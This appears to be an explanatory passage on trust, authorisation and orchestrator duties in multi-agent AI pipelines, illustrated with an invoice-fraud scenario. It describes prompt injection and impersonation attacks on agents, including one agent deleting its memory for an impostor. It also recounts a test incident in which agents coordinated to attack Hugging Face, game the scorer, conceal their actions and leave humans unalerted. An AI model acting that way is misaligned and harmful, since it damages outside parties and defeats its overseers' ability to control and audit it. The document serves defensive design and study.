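A language model receives text, and anyone can write "From: the finance officer". The software around the model therefore has to verify the sender, usually with a digital signature. The sender's software combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code. The receiver's software uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key produced that code for exactly that message. If someone changes £4,200 to £4,300 in transit, the check fails. The signed text also needs a serial number and a time, or an attacker could copy a genuine payment order and send it again.

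A signature would not have stopped the false change of bank details. The reader agent would have signed the thief's account number without recognizing the fraud, and the checker would have correctly confirmed that the record came from the reader. An agent that mistakes a planted line for an instruction also sends validly signed messages, because the software holds the key and signs whatever the model produces.

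Without such a check, agents rely on cues that are easy to fake. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage, a command line and access to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, sometimes as attackers. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel they already shared, the agent noticed that the account's fixed ID was not the owner's and refused to comply. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent accepted them as its owner, deleted files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access.

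The agent had shown that it could tell the two accounts apart, but no rule enforced outside the model made it check the ID every time. In other cases, agents knew they were dealing with someone other than their owner and complied anyway, for example by disclosing emails. These were failures of authorisation, so better authentication would not have helped. The eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* are good evidence that these failures happen in running systems, but they do not show how often.

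### Agent2Agent and agents from outside

Companies whose agents work together have to agree on how those agents identify themselves. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol for this that Google introduced in 2025 and later passed to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, provider, skills, web address and the kinds of login it accepts. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect any changes to it. A calling agent proves its identity with the same methods that other web services use, and sends its credentials with the message but outside the text that the model reads. The company that runs the receiving agent then decides what each caller may do.

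According to the developers' notes that accompany A2A's sample code, developers should treat any agent beyond their direct control as potentially untrusted, and everything it sends, including its agent card, as untrusted input. If a developer feeds the card's description of the agent's skills into a model's prompt without cleaning it, a hostile agent can plant instructions there before the two agents have exchanged any messages.

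With A2A, Hartley Castings' billing agent can show that it belongs to the company, and the buyer can record that this agent may query invoices but not change bank details. The buyer cannot use A2A to check whether what the agent reports is true. A signed card also shows only who published it, so a fraudster who registers a company with a similar name can sign a valid card.

### The confused deputy

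A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions for a requester who lacks them. The name comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy about a compiler that kept statistics on which language features people used. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it stored these statistics, which also contained the computer's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler never checked on whose behalf it was writing.

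The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. If it checks only whether it can pay the account in the message, the check will always pass.

One remedy is to make permissions shrink as a task passes from agent to agent. A delegation chain is the sequence from the first principal through each agent that passed the task on. Let *P₁* to *Pₙ* be the sets of actions that the parties in the chain may take. The effective permission at the end is their intersection, the actions that appear in every set:

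*E = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ*

Adding an agent to the chain can remove actions from *E* but can never add one. Take the chain from the finance officer through the orchestrator to the payment agent:

- Officer = {read invoices, read register, edit register, pay registered accounts}
- Orchestrator = {read invoices, read register, pay registered accounts}
- Payment agent = {read register, pay registered accounts, pay new accounts}

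The intersection of the permissions is {read register, pay registered accounts}. The payment agent's bank connection would let it pay a new account, but the officer may not order such a payment, so the agent may not make it in this chain. The thief's account is not on the register, so the payment fails. If the reader, which may only read invoices, starts a request of its own, it shares no permissions with the payment agent and nothing happens.

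Limits on amounts work in the same way. If the officer may order payments up to £50,000, the orchestrator up to £10,000 and the payment agent up to £100,000, the effective limit is £10,000. This limit would stop the misread £42,000 even when the purchase order set no price, but it would let through a £4,200 invoice misread as £9,200.

Software can enforce these shrinking limits by attaching them to a token, a record that an agent must present before it can act. Researchers at Google and elsewhere described one kind, called macaroons, in 2014. Any holder of a macaroon can add a restriction before passing it on, but nobody can remove one. OpenAI's 2025 edition makes the model itself responsible for keeping to a scope agreed with the user, ideally recorded in fields such as the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. An agent that delegates must make sure its subagents stay within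 the same scope. A company can go further and give each subagent less authority, since the reader needs none of the officer's power to pay.

Strict intersection can block legitimate work, as Hardy's example shows. The compiler was supposed to update its statistics file, but its users had no permission to write there, so with intersected permissions it could never have recorded any statistics. Many useful deputies do things that the requester may not do directly. A payroll agent, for example, uses bank details that the manager who requests the pay run has no right to see. The company then has to separate what the agent does as part of its own duties from what it does at a requester's direction.

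The more serious gap is that intersection limits what kind of action a requester can cause, but not who chooses the details. The reader supplied the account number and the amount, even though it never delegated anything and so has no place in the chain from the officer to the payment agent. Counting the reader as a link would block every payment, because every payment depends on what it read and its permissions don't include payments.

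### Labels, forms and approved channels

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and which agents handled it. A provenance label attaches that record to the data itself. An account number might be labelled "from an emailed PDF, extracted by the reader", and the amount "from the same PDF, matched to a purchase order by the checker". Software can then apply a rule such as "never pay an account number whose only source is an email". Such rules cover the gap that intersection leaves. The labels also help investigators work out later where a wrong figure entered.

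Labels are lost when an agent rewrites the data in its own words, as the multi-agent tests of CaMeL showed, so software has to carry them outside the text. In an invoice pipeline, nearly all the data comes from outside, so a rule that distrusts all outside data would block every invoice. Someone has to decide what counts as confirmation for each field, such as the purchase order for the amount and the supplier register for the account. A label also records where data came from without showing that it is correct. If a thief has already persuaded a clerk to change the register, the false account number will still be labelled as coming from a trusted source.

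Structured handoffs are better at blocking unauthorized instructions than at catching false information. A reader agent that can send only a fixed set of fields has nowhere to write "the supplier asks you to update its record". That protection is lost once a designer adds a free-text "notes" field, and someone will eventually have good reasons to want one. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, sending the record as JSON also signals to the receiving model that the contents are data. A fixed format doesn't stop false values, so a wrong account number still passes if it has the right length.

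An approved list of channels restricts where messages can come from. The company might let the payment agent accept requests only from the checker's internal queue, and let officers approve payments only in the finance system. A chat message in the officer's name is then rejected, and nobody has to judge whether it sounds like the officer. Such a list would have stopped the impostor in *Agents of Chaos*, who succeeded by opening a new channel. It would not have stopped the thief's invoice, which came through only approved channels, starting with the invoice inbox.

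### Scoring messages by attention

The mechanisms described so far don't measure the quality of a message. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, try to measure it from inside a language model. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation, they define trustworthiness along six dimensions: factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of writing. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 messages between agents, in which each untrustworthy message fails on exactly one dimension and another class of messages fails on none.

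Their method, A-Trust, uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called heads. For a message of *n* tokens with attention weights *α₁* to *αₙ*, the score for one head in one layer of the model is the geometric mean:

*Attn = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)*

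Averaging each head's score over the layers leaves one number per head. Llama 3.1 8B, the small open model in the main analysis, has 32 heads in each layer, so every message becomes a list of 32 numbers. For each dimension, a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) turns the list into a probability that the message fails on that dimension.

Untrustworthy messages drew more attention than sound ones, and certain heads reacted to particular faults, with head 2 standing out for irrelevance, head 21 for lack of clarity and head 27 for bad writing. On messages not used to train the regressions, A-Trust separated faulty from sound messages more clearly than either perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, or GPT-4o's ratings of each message. He and colleagues then built a management system around the scores. It blocks messages that score above a threshold and records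 each agent's violations so that it can restrict repeat offenders. They report that this made multi-agent systems significantly more robust to malicious messages.

They also conclude that models register untrustworthiness internally without expressing it in their answers. The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the ratings came from GPT-4o and the attention patterns from a different model. The regressions may also have partly learned a writing style. GPT-4o wrote the examples for four of the six dimensions, following prompts designed to produce each fault, and the test messages came from the same dataset as the training messages.

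For the invoice pipeline, the main problem is that none of the six dimensions covers who sent the message or whether the sender may ask for what it wants. The thief's record is relevant, consistent, clear and well written, though it fails on factual accuracy. The examples for that dimension came from FEVER, a public collection of claims for fact-checking. A model may recognise a false claim about a famous person from its training, but no model has learned Hartley Castings' account number. The running record has the same gap, since a reader that faithfully copies forged pages would appear reliable.

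The thresholds also need care. He and colleagues choose each one to maximise the rates of correct decisions minus the rates of wrong ones, which simplifies to 2 × (*TVR* − *FVR*), where *TVR* is the share of bad messages that the system flags and *FVR* is the share of good messages that it flags. This weights the two rates equally, however rare bad messages are and however much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a threshold flags 90% of bad messages and 5% of good ones, and one message in a thousand is bad. Of 100,000 messages, the system flags 90 bad ones and 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged messages are bad. A score like this might be useful for choosing which messages to check again, but it would be a poor reason to block a payment and a worse one to release it.

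### An approval that another agent relays

The checker tells the orchestrator, "The officer has approved the new account." Under Anthropic's rule, this message is a report that an approval exists, because it is a subagent's output. The orchestrator can then look for the approval.

The case is harder when the orchestrator says the same thing to the payment agent, because the orchestrator is the payment agent's principal and its instructions have some authority. But the orchestrator cannot delegate authority it does not have. If the company requires a person to approve new accounts, the orchestrator's message is again only a report of approval, however firmly it is worded. The payment agent's software should check for the approval in a record that only the officer's login can create.

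That entry should name the invoice, the account and the amount. A bare "approved" is dangerous even when genuine, because an agent could attach it to a different payment, either by mistake or by following a planted instruction. Even a genuine, specific approval doesn't show that the officer checked the payment properly. OpenAI's 2025 edition warns that asking people to confirm trivial steps could teach them to confirm everything automatically. If a company sends its officer two hundred approval requests a day, the officer will probably approve the payment to the false account just as quickly as the others.

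### A request to stop or be more careful

It seems right for the payment agent to ask for less proof when a message of doubtful origin asks it to hold an invoice until Monday. Anthropic applies this asymmetry to unverified text that claims to come from the operator. Claude should give such text no more than a user's trust if the text would unlock behaviour that is normally off, but can be less wary of a request for more caution. In Anthropic's example, the operator has allowed swearing and a doubtful message asks Claude not to swear. Claude can comply, because it would do the same if a user had asked.

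For that reason, an agent can decide whether to act on a message by asking whether it would do the same for the least trusted party who could have written it. A payment agent might well hold one invoice over a weekend at anyone's request, since a false alarm would only make the payment slightly late. It should not freeze all payments for a month on the same evidence, because an attacker could then easily harm both the company and the suppliers who go unpaid.

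The test also has to apply to a request's effect, not its wording. "Stop holding invoice 881" releases money, and "Stop running the duplicate check, it is flagging good invoices" removes a safeguard. In *Agents of Chaos*, the impostor's requests included deleting the agent's memory, which might look like a kind of shutdown but is much harder to undo than a pause.

An agent should, however, comply with a stop request from someone with real authority even if it disagrees. Anthropic wants Claude to do this when asked to pause, provided the request really comes from Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 edition also requires an agent that delegates to make sure its subagents respect stop requests. In the invoice pipeline, a stop request therefore has to reach the payment agent before the next transfer, preferably through software that can cut off the agent's access to the bank without waiting for the orchestrator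 to pass on the message.

### An orchestrator that has itself been misled

When the reader reports the supposed change of bank, the orchestrator treats the report as information, as Anthropic and OpenAI intend. If the orchestrator believes the report and tells the payment agent to pay the new account, the payment agent receives that as an instruction from a principal. It then follows the thief's instruction, which the rule was supposed to prevent, even though every agent has followed the rule.

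The limits on a principal's authority help only a little here. A subagent should give an orchestrator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows, but suppliers do change banks, so the instruction has a plausible business reason. The check against the supplier register protects the company because its result doesn't depend on who sent the instruction.

A principal can also be misled about a source it has told the agent to obey. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to add instructions to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative rights. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the suspicious steps and ask before doing anything.

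*Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case. A researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a web page that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added rules, and the agent acted on them, including by trying to get other agents to shut down. OpenAI's hypothetical assistant could catch the altered wiki because the new steps contradicted ordinary security practice. It would have a much harder time detecting an edit that changed only a bank account number.

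### A peer agent from another company

Hartley Castings' billing agent writes to the checker: "Invoice 881 replaces invoice 880. Please pay to the account below." Anthropic would class the sender as a non-principal agent, to which Claude should be courteous as long as it is courteous in return. Claude need not follow its instructions and can treat it with suspicion if it turns out to be adversarial. In OpenAI's scheme, a message that arrives through a tool has no authority unless a principal delegates some to it.

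The supplier can still withdraw its own invoice or accept a lower amount, and the buyer has no reason to insist on paying invoice 880 as well. "No authority" therefore means that the buyer's own principals determine which of the supplier's decisions the pipeline acts on, not that those decisions have no effect. An authorisation list for outside agents could let a verified supplier cancel or reduce its own invoices automatically, while staff handle any request to increase or redirect a payment.

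The supplier is the best authority on its own bank account, so if the message really comes from Hartley Castings, the account number is very probably right. Authentication did not give similar assurance about the reader's record. A verified A2A identity would therefore be strong evidence for the account number, and certainly stronger than a letterhead.

A valid signature is still not quite enough, since an attacker who has taken over the billing agent can send the false number under Hartley Castings' real identity. A call to the phone number on file goes through a person and a channel that the attacker may not control.

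## The duties of an orchestrating agent

In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator seems to be the one that should identify the need for a phone call to Hartley Castings, since it received the finance officer's request and handed out the work. If it misses the new account and £4,200 goes to a thief, people will naturally call it responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings, and not all of them can apply to software.

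### Four meanings of "responsible"

An agent causes an outcome if the outcome depends on what the agent did. An agent has a duty if its role requires something of it. Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty.

Causing a loss, breaching a duty, having to explain the loss and owing money for it do not always go together. The reader helps cause the loss when it copies the thief's account number, but it breaches no duty, because its task is to copy the page. A checker that skips its comparison on an invoice that happens to be correct breaches a duty but causes no harm. The finance director may have to explain the loss to the board without having touched the payment. The company may owe Hartley Castings interest for paying late even if nobody at the company was careless.

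Software can have duties in a modest sense. Its role comes with a standard, it can take that standard into account when it acts, and people can tell afterwards whether it met it. A language model can read "tell the officer about any new account" and apply it to a case the designers did not foresee, such as a supplier that asks for payment through a third company. Saying that the model has this duty does not require settling whether it understands the instruction or could feel guilty about ignoring it. Defining the duty is useful because developers then know what to write in the prompt and what to test, and an investigator can later compare what the agent did with what it should have done.

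Software is harder to hold accountable than an employee. An agent can help explain what happened by producing a log or answering questions, but it cannot bear the consequences in the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. They want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes accountability as a relation among designers, operators, auditors, vendors, regulators and the people a decision affects. It does not list agents among these parties, who must share evidence of how the decision came about for accountability to work.

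Some researchers use the word "accountable" more freely. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal Google DeepMind published in February, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that agents are accountable for the whole of any task they accept and cannot escape this by blaming subcontractors. This is reasonable as a statement of duty, since the orchestrator has to treat a subcontractor's mistake as a fault in its own work and deal with it. But it doesn't follow that the orchestrator can bear the resulting loss.

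### Why the duties fall on the orchestrator

The argument for giving these duties to the orchestrator is that it has the powers needed to carry them out. In *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents as it needs them, the orchestrator rather than the subagent chooses the instruction, the context from earlier attempts, the model that will do the work and the tools it may use.

The orchestrator is also the only agent that sees the whole task. The reader works on a page, the checker on two figures and the payment agent on one transfer. Only the orchestrator received the request to pay the month's *approved* invoices, so only it can notice that invoice 881 was never on the approved list. Its early decisions matter too. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor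 of failure.

But this argument gives an orchestrator duties only as far as its powers extend. In the invoice pipeline, the company picked the four subagents and gave the payment agent its bank access before the orchestrator received any request. If the subagent that reads invoices runs on a model too weak for scanned ones, the company made that choice, and the orchestrator can at most report the problem. An orchestrator that creates its own subagents, as in *AOrchestra*, is more accountable for the instructions it writes, and its developers have more to test.

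From these powers one can derive seven duties. An orchestrator should:

1. specify each task;
2. choose a delegate that is fit for it;
3. pass on no more permission than the task needs;
4. check the results against the original request;
5. stop subagents that nobody is supervising any more;
6. report problems to a human;
7. keep a record.

The orchestrator controls the assignment, so it has to specify tasks, choose delegates and limit their permissions. It has to check results against the request because no other agent has the request. It is responsible for stopping subagents because it started them. It also has to report problems and keep a record because the people who are accountable cannot otherwise find out what happened.

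### Before the work starts

"Deal with the Hartley invoice" is a poor assignment because it doesn't tell the reading agent whether a new account number matters. Anthropic's engineers found that an assignment needs an objective, format, sources and limits. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends also stating what counts as success and when to stop and report uncertainty. Here, the orchestrator might name invoice 881, list the fields to extract, and tell the reading agent to leave an unreadable field empty and flag any request on the page to change stored details.

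Tomašev and colleagues add a stricter condition, which they call contract-first decomposition. An agent should delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent should keep splitting the task until somebody can verify each part. "Make sure this invoice is genuine" fails this condition, but the orchestrator can split it into checks on whether the amount matches the purchase order, whether the account is on the supplier register, and whether the company has already paid an invoice with that number. Ordinary software can do all three. It can't check whether the goods actually arrived, so the orchestrator should ask someone in the warehouse.

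An orchestrator choosing a delegate should match its trust to what the agent can do. A good record is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because an agent can build one by accepting only easy tasks, as Tomašev and colleagues note. For example, an agent that has never misread a typed invoice may still be bad at reading handwritten ones. Labels are worse evidence than records. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), the orchestrator let a subagent execute commands when a misleading label placed the subagent in the orchestrator's own model family.

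The company has the same duty when it chooses the orchestrator. *The Harness Effect* (2026) measured how reliably different models delegate to subagents. The two strongest scored 0.86 and 0.85, two others scored 0.70 and 0.58, and fast-tier models scored 0.42 to 0.45. A company that runs its orchestrator on a fast model to save money may be giving these duties to an agent that cannot perform them.

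Limiting permissions can require the orchestrator to override a default. Under the orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a delegation benchmark, subagents inherit their parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file changes this. An invoice orchestrator working under such a default would give the subagent that reads invoices the power to pay them just by creating it. The duty to limit permissions requires that a subagent have none until the orchestrator grants them. The reading agent then gets read access to one folder, and the payment agent gets permission to make one payment of £4,200 to Hartley Castings' registered account before the end of the day.

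Tomašev and colleagues also suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. An agent may be competent to make a payment but unable to judge well which other agents should be allowed to. A company could let its orchestrator request payments but have ordinary software grant payment rights.

### While the work runs

Suppose the officer approves sixty invoices, and Hartley Castings sends invoice 881 twice, once as a bill and once attached to a reminder. The reader copies both accurately, the checker matches both to the same purchase order, and the payment agent makes two correct transfers. The company pays twice even though every subagent has done its part. Reid and colleagues call this a task verification gap, and recommend checking the system's final output against the user's original task. Here the orchestrator could compare the proposed payments with the officer's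 list and find sixty-one payments for sixty invoices. It would have to do this before the transfers, because a bank may not be able to reverse them.

When subagents delegate further, the orchestrator cannot check everything itself. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates part of the task to C, Tomašev and colleagues want B to verify C's work and send A a signed statement that it has. A then checks B's own work and uses the statement to confirm that B checked C's. This saves A from repeating every check, but A now depends on B's ability to judge C's work, without which the statement is worth little.

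An orchestrator may finish, crash or run out of its budget while its subagents are still working. If the officer then withdraws approval for an invoice, a payment agent that keeps retrying a failed transfer could still pay it. The orchestrator should therefore shut down its subagents before it stops, and their permissions should also expire automatically in case it crashes first. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel permissions along the whole delegation chain when an agent behaves suspiciously. If a payment agent is stopped in the middle of a bank transfer, the company may not know whether the money left. The agent should record each transfer before starting it so that someone can check.

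Tomašev and colleagues make an orchestrator's response to a failed task depend on whether the damage is reversible. The orchestrator can reassign a reversible task by itself, but when an irreversible and important task fails, it should stop the work or bring in a human. For example, if the reader returns a blank amount, the orchestrator can try another reader. If an invoice lists a new bank account, the orchestrator should report the change to the officer, including the old account number, the new one, and the fact that the new one comes only from an emailed PDF. A message that said only "Please approve invoice 881" would leave out the problem.

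Finally, the record must show whether a decision was sound. Solozobov distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct the decision and judge whether it was adequate. A log entry reading "invoice 881 checked, passed" is evidence only of the process. An investigator would also need to know that the checker compared the amount but not the account, and that the orchestrator took "passed" to cover both. Reid and colleagues recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as what it received. Where possible, the surrounding software should write the log, because an orchestrator's own summary may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the loss.

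### How much an orchestrator can manage

Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from the study of human organisations that affect whether an orchestrator can carry out these duties. The first, span of control, is the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, it determines how many orchestrators a company needs for a given number of subagents, and how many agents a person can oversee without becoming tired and careless. The right number depends on the work, because critical tasks justify closer and more expensive supervision than routine ones.

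Claude Code allows twenty subagents to run at once by default, and three layers of nesting, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. That may be more than an orchestrator can check properly. If twenty subagents split a thousand invoices evenly, each returns fifty records. An orchestrator can probably check these if it only has to compare totals, but probably not if it has to judge fifty unusual payment requests from each subagent. In that case, the company would do better to add a second orchestrator or send fewer cases through.

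The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and system instructions set its boundaries in current AI systems, so a model complies with any request that breaks no firm rule. An instruction to pay £4,200 to a named supplier is well inside the zone. In a long chain, a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent because no single instruction looks bad enough to question. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a request is technically safe but ambiguous in context, and to challenge it or ask a human.

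An orchestrator can narrow its subagents' zone of indifference by telling them what to object to. If the payment agent's assignment includes "refuse if the account has changed since the last payment", the agent has a definite reason to push back, even against the orchestrator. A general instruction to be sceptical would probably work less well, as the chemistry-laboratory experiment suggested. It could also flood the officer with questions, so Tomašev and colleagues want friction to rise with uncertainty and the stakes.

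### Liability firebreaks

In a long delegation chain, the user cannot reasonably audit an agent five steps away. Normally, in the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, liability would follow the chain of agreements. If C's mistake harms A, A claims from B, and B claims from C. This can leave a user waiting while the parties argue. Their remedy is a liability firebreak, a point set in advance at which an agent must do one of two things:

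- take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without passing it on, so that it in effect insures the user against its subagents' failures; or
- halt, and ask the human principal for renewed authority.

*RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, describes a logistics orchestrator that is allowed to book freight up to a fee ceiling. It passes the search to a broker agent, which passes the booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent commits to a port slot at a price above the ceiling, and nobody can effectively undo the commitment. According to *RAILS*, there is no settled answer to which of the three agents is responsible for the breach.

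Suppose the spending ceiling is £5,000 and the booking costs £6,200. With a firebreak before the booking, the broker would have to accept liability for the £1,200 excess and any later trouble with the carrier, or stop until the human principal raised the ceiling. The firebreak would settle who covers a loss before it occurs, which is easier than settling it afterwards, but it would not show who was at fault.

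### What an agent that owns nothing can promise

The broker agent does not have £1,200. Such an agent can meaningfully take on liability only if another party guarantees payment, which can be arranged in a few ways.

The simplest way to cover losses is for the company that runs the orchestrating agent to promise in advance to pay for them. The agent then triggers that promise, much as a purchasing clerk can bind an employer up to a certain amount. The company has to set a limit, because otherwise the agent could commit it to unlimited losses. If there is no such promise, the law determines which people or companies must pay.

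A deposit makes the promise more credible. Tomašev and colleagues describe a system in which the agent that accepts a task places money in escrow before starting. The delegating agent can challenge the result within a fixed period by posting a matching sum. If software cannot resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the deposit is forfeited. The money still comes from a person or company, and it covers losses only up to the amount deposited, so a £1,000 deposit would leave £41,000 of a £42,000 mistake uncovered.

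The agent might also stake its reputation. *RAILS* would give each agent a lasting record of its own performance, whom it chose to delegate to, and on what terms. A bad record might lose the agent future work, but it would not compensate the victim. The penalty is also weak if the operator can restart the same agent under a new name.

Taking on liability is almost meaningless inside one company, because the company owns the orchestrator, the payment agent and the missing money, and would only be compensating itself. So in the invoice pipeline, only the option to halt is of much use. The company could decide beforehand to let payments to registered accounts proceed at its own risk, but to stop any payment to a new account until the officer renews the orchestrator's authority.

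Even halting can go wrong if the officer has no real chance to judge the case. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", Elish's earlier term for an arrangement in which a person without meaningful control is there to take the blame. An officer who sees only an account number and an "approve" button would be in that position. The firebreak needs to give the officer enough information and time to refuse.

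### An orchestrator that receives only results

One objection to all these duties is that an orchestrator knows little about how its subagents reached their answers. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a framework for personal agents, treats this as an advantage because it keeps the orchestrator's context from filling up as the task becomes more complex. An orchestrator that read everything its subagents read would lose much of the benefit of using them.

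The objection rules out a duty to supervise every step, but it is weaker against a duty to check results, because checking often requires evidence rather than reasoning. The orchestrator needs the entry from the supplier register, which it can ask for in the original assignment, but not an explanation of how the checker matched the account. *The Harness Effect* describes a system that returns a limited summary to the orchestrator and carries the citations separately, so the sources remain available without crowding the orchestrator's context.

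For important tasks, Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring intermediate steps as well, but they caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happened inside it. Access to more reasoning would therefore help an orchestrator only somewhat. Some answers, such as a subagent's judgment that nothing on a page looked odd, cannot come with evidence that the orchestrator could check. The orchestrator should then lower its confidence or have a second agent look at the page.

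### A single point of failure

When one agent has so many duties, its failure can also bring down the whole pipeline. Tomašev and colleagues concede this about any centralised arrangement, and add that a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck. They suggest using markets instead, in which agents bid for tasks and a backup takes over automatically if the chosen agent misses a deadline. But in a market, a task may pass back and forth between barely qualified agents, and one failure may set off a series of expensive reassignments.

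For the invoice pipeline, a market seems excessive. A better answer is that the orchestrator can have a duty to check without being the only check. The software around the payment agent can consult the supplier register regardless of what the orchestrator decides, the officer can have a stop button that bypasses the orchestrator, and the log can be stored where the orchestrator can't write to it. With these safeguards, if the orchestrator fails, the company loses its best chance of catching errors such as the double payment, but a thief still can't have money sent to a new account. The objection is much stronger against a pipeline in which the orchestrator holds every permission and every warning goes through it.

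Removing the orchestrator doesn't remove coordination either. When nobody appoints a coordinator, agents may produce one themselves.

### A coordinator nobody appointed

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

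On 8 July one stuck agent left a request for help in a shared software repository, and others replied. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents used the repository as an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also tried to disguise what they had done.

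The agent that did most to organise the earlier work had no official role. It called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of its name). It arrived about ten hours after the board began, received a file of notes from the board's founder and soon reasoned that it should build a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and many recipients then delegated parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, Wijk and colleagues found 9 that had received assignments originating with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half.

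Agents other than PHASEONE[big] were the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face itself. One of them, JAN183411, at one point told the "swarm" to hold while it prepared the next step, and at least some agents reasoned that they had to respect the hold. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. In one case, an agent paused because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

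Orders from coordinators only partly explained why agents joined. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. They found a direct assignment or a division of labour in 25, and an interest in the scorer in 97. Most of these agents were already interested in what the coordinators were offering, so a subagent that refused every unauthorised order might still have joined on its own initiative.

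The incident also exposes a gap in the list of seven duties, which assumes that a principal has given the orchestrator its task. PHASEONE[big] performed several of the duties rather well. It gave specific assignments, divided the work to avoid duplication, asked other agents to audit its results and had recruiters look for agents suited to particular experiments, all of which made an unauthorised project more effective. An agent without a mandate from a principal should not be specifying tasks or choosing delegates. Its remaining duties are to stop the agents it has set to work and tell a human.

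A search of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the message board, and none followed through. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Another noted that it had no user to notify, and others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority. An orchestrator with a duty to report therefore needs an instruction that makes reporting part of its task and a channel that reaches a person. An invoice orchestrator should have both before it handles any money, because it may not look for a channel once something has gone wrong.

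A channel also needs a recipient who will act. OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on 27 June, before the attack, which led staff to discover that agents in an earlier ExploitGym run were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the repository, but the leaders handling the response did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI detected the new activity only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer.

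OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as dangerous actions "that no human directed". That describes the cause of the actions but doesn't change who is accountable for them. Nobody appointed PHASEONE[big] as coordinator, but OpenAI started every agent on the board, set their budgets, reduced their safeguards and had the authority to end the test. A company that runs many agents side by side has to answer for the coordinators that emerge among them as well as the ones it designs.

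The investigators faced a version of the orchestrator's problem themselves. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents often managed subagents of their own. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Wijk and colleagues spot-checked what they could, published the errors they knew of, and warned which classifications they had not had time to inspect.

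## The people and companies who answer for an orchestrator

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, make a contract on its own account or be a defendant in court. When the invoice pipeline sends £4,200 to a thief, the thief owes the money, but the company may never find them. The loss then falls on the developer of the model, the company that deployed the pipeline, the finance officer who used it, or a firm that supplied one of the subagents.

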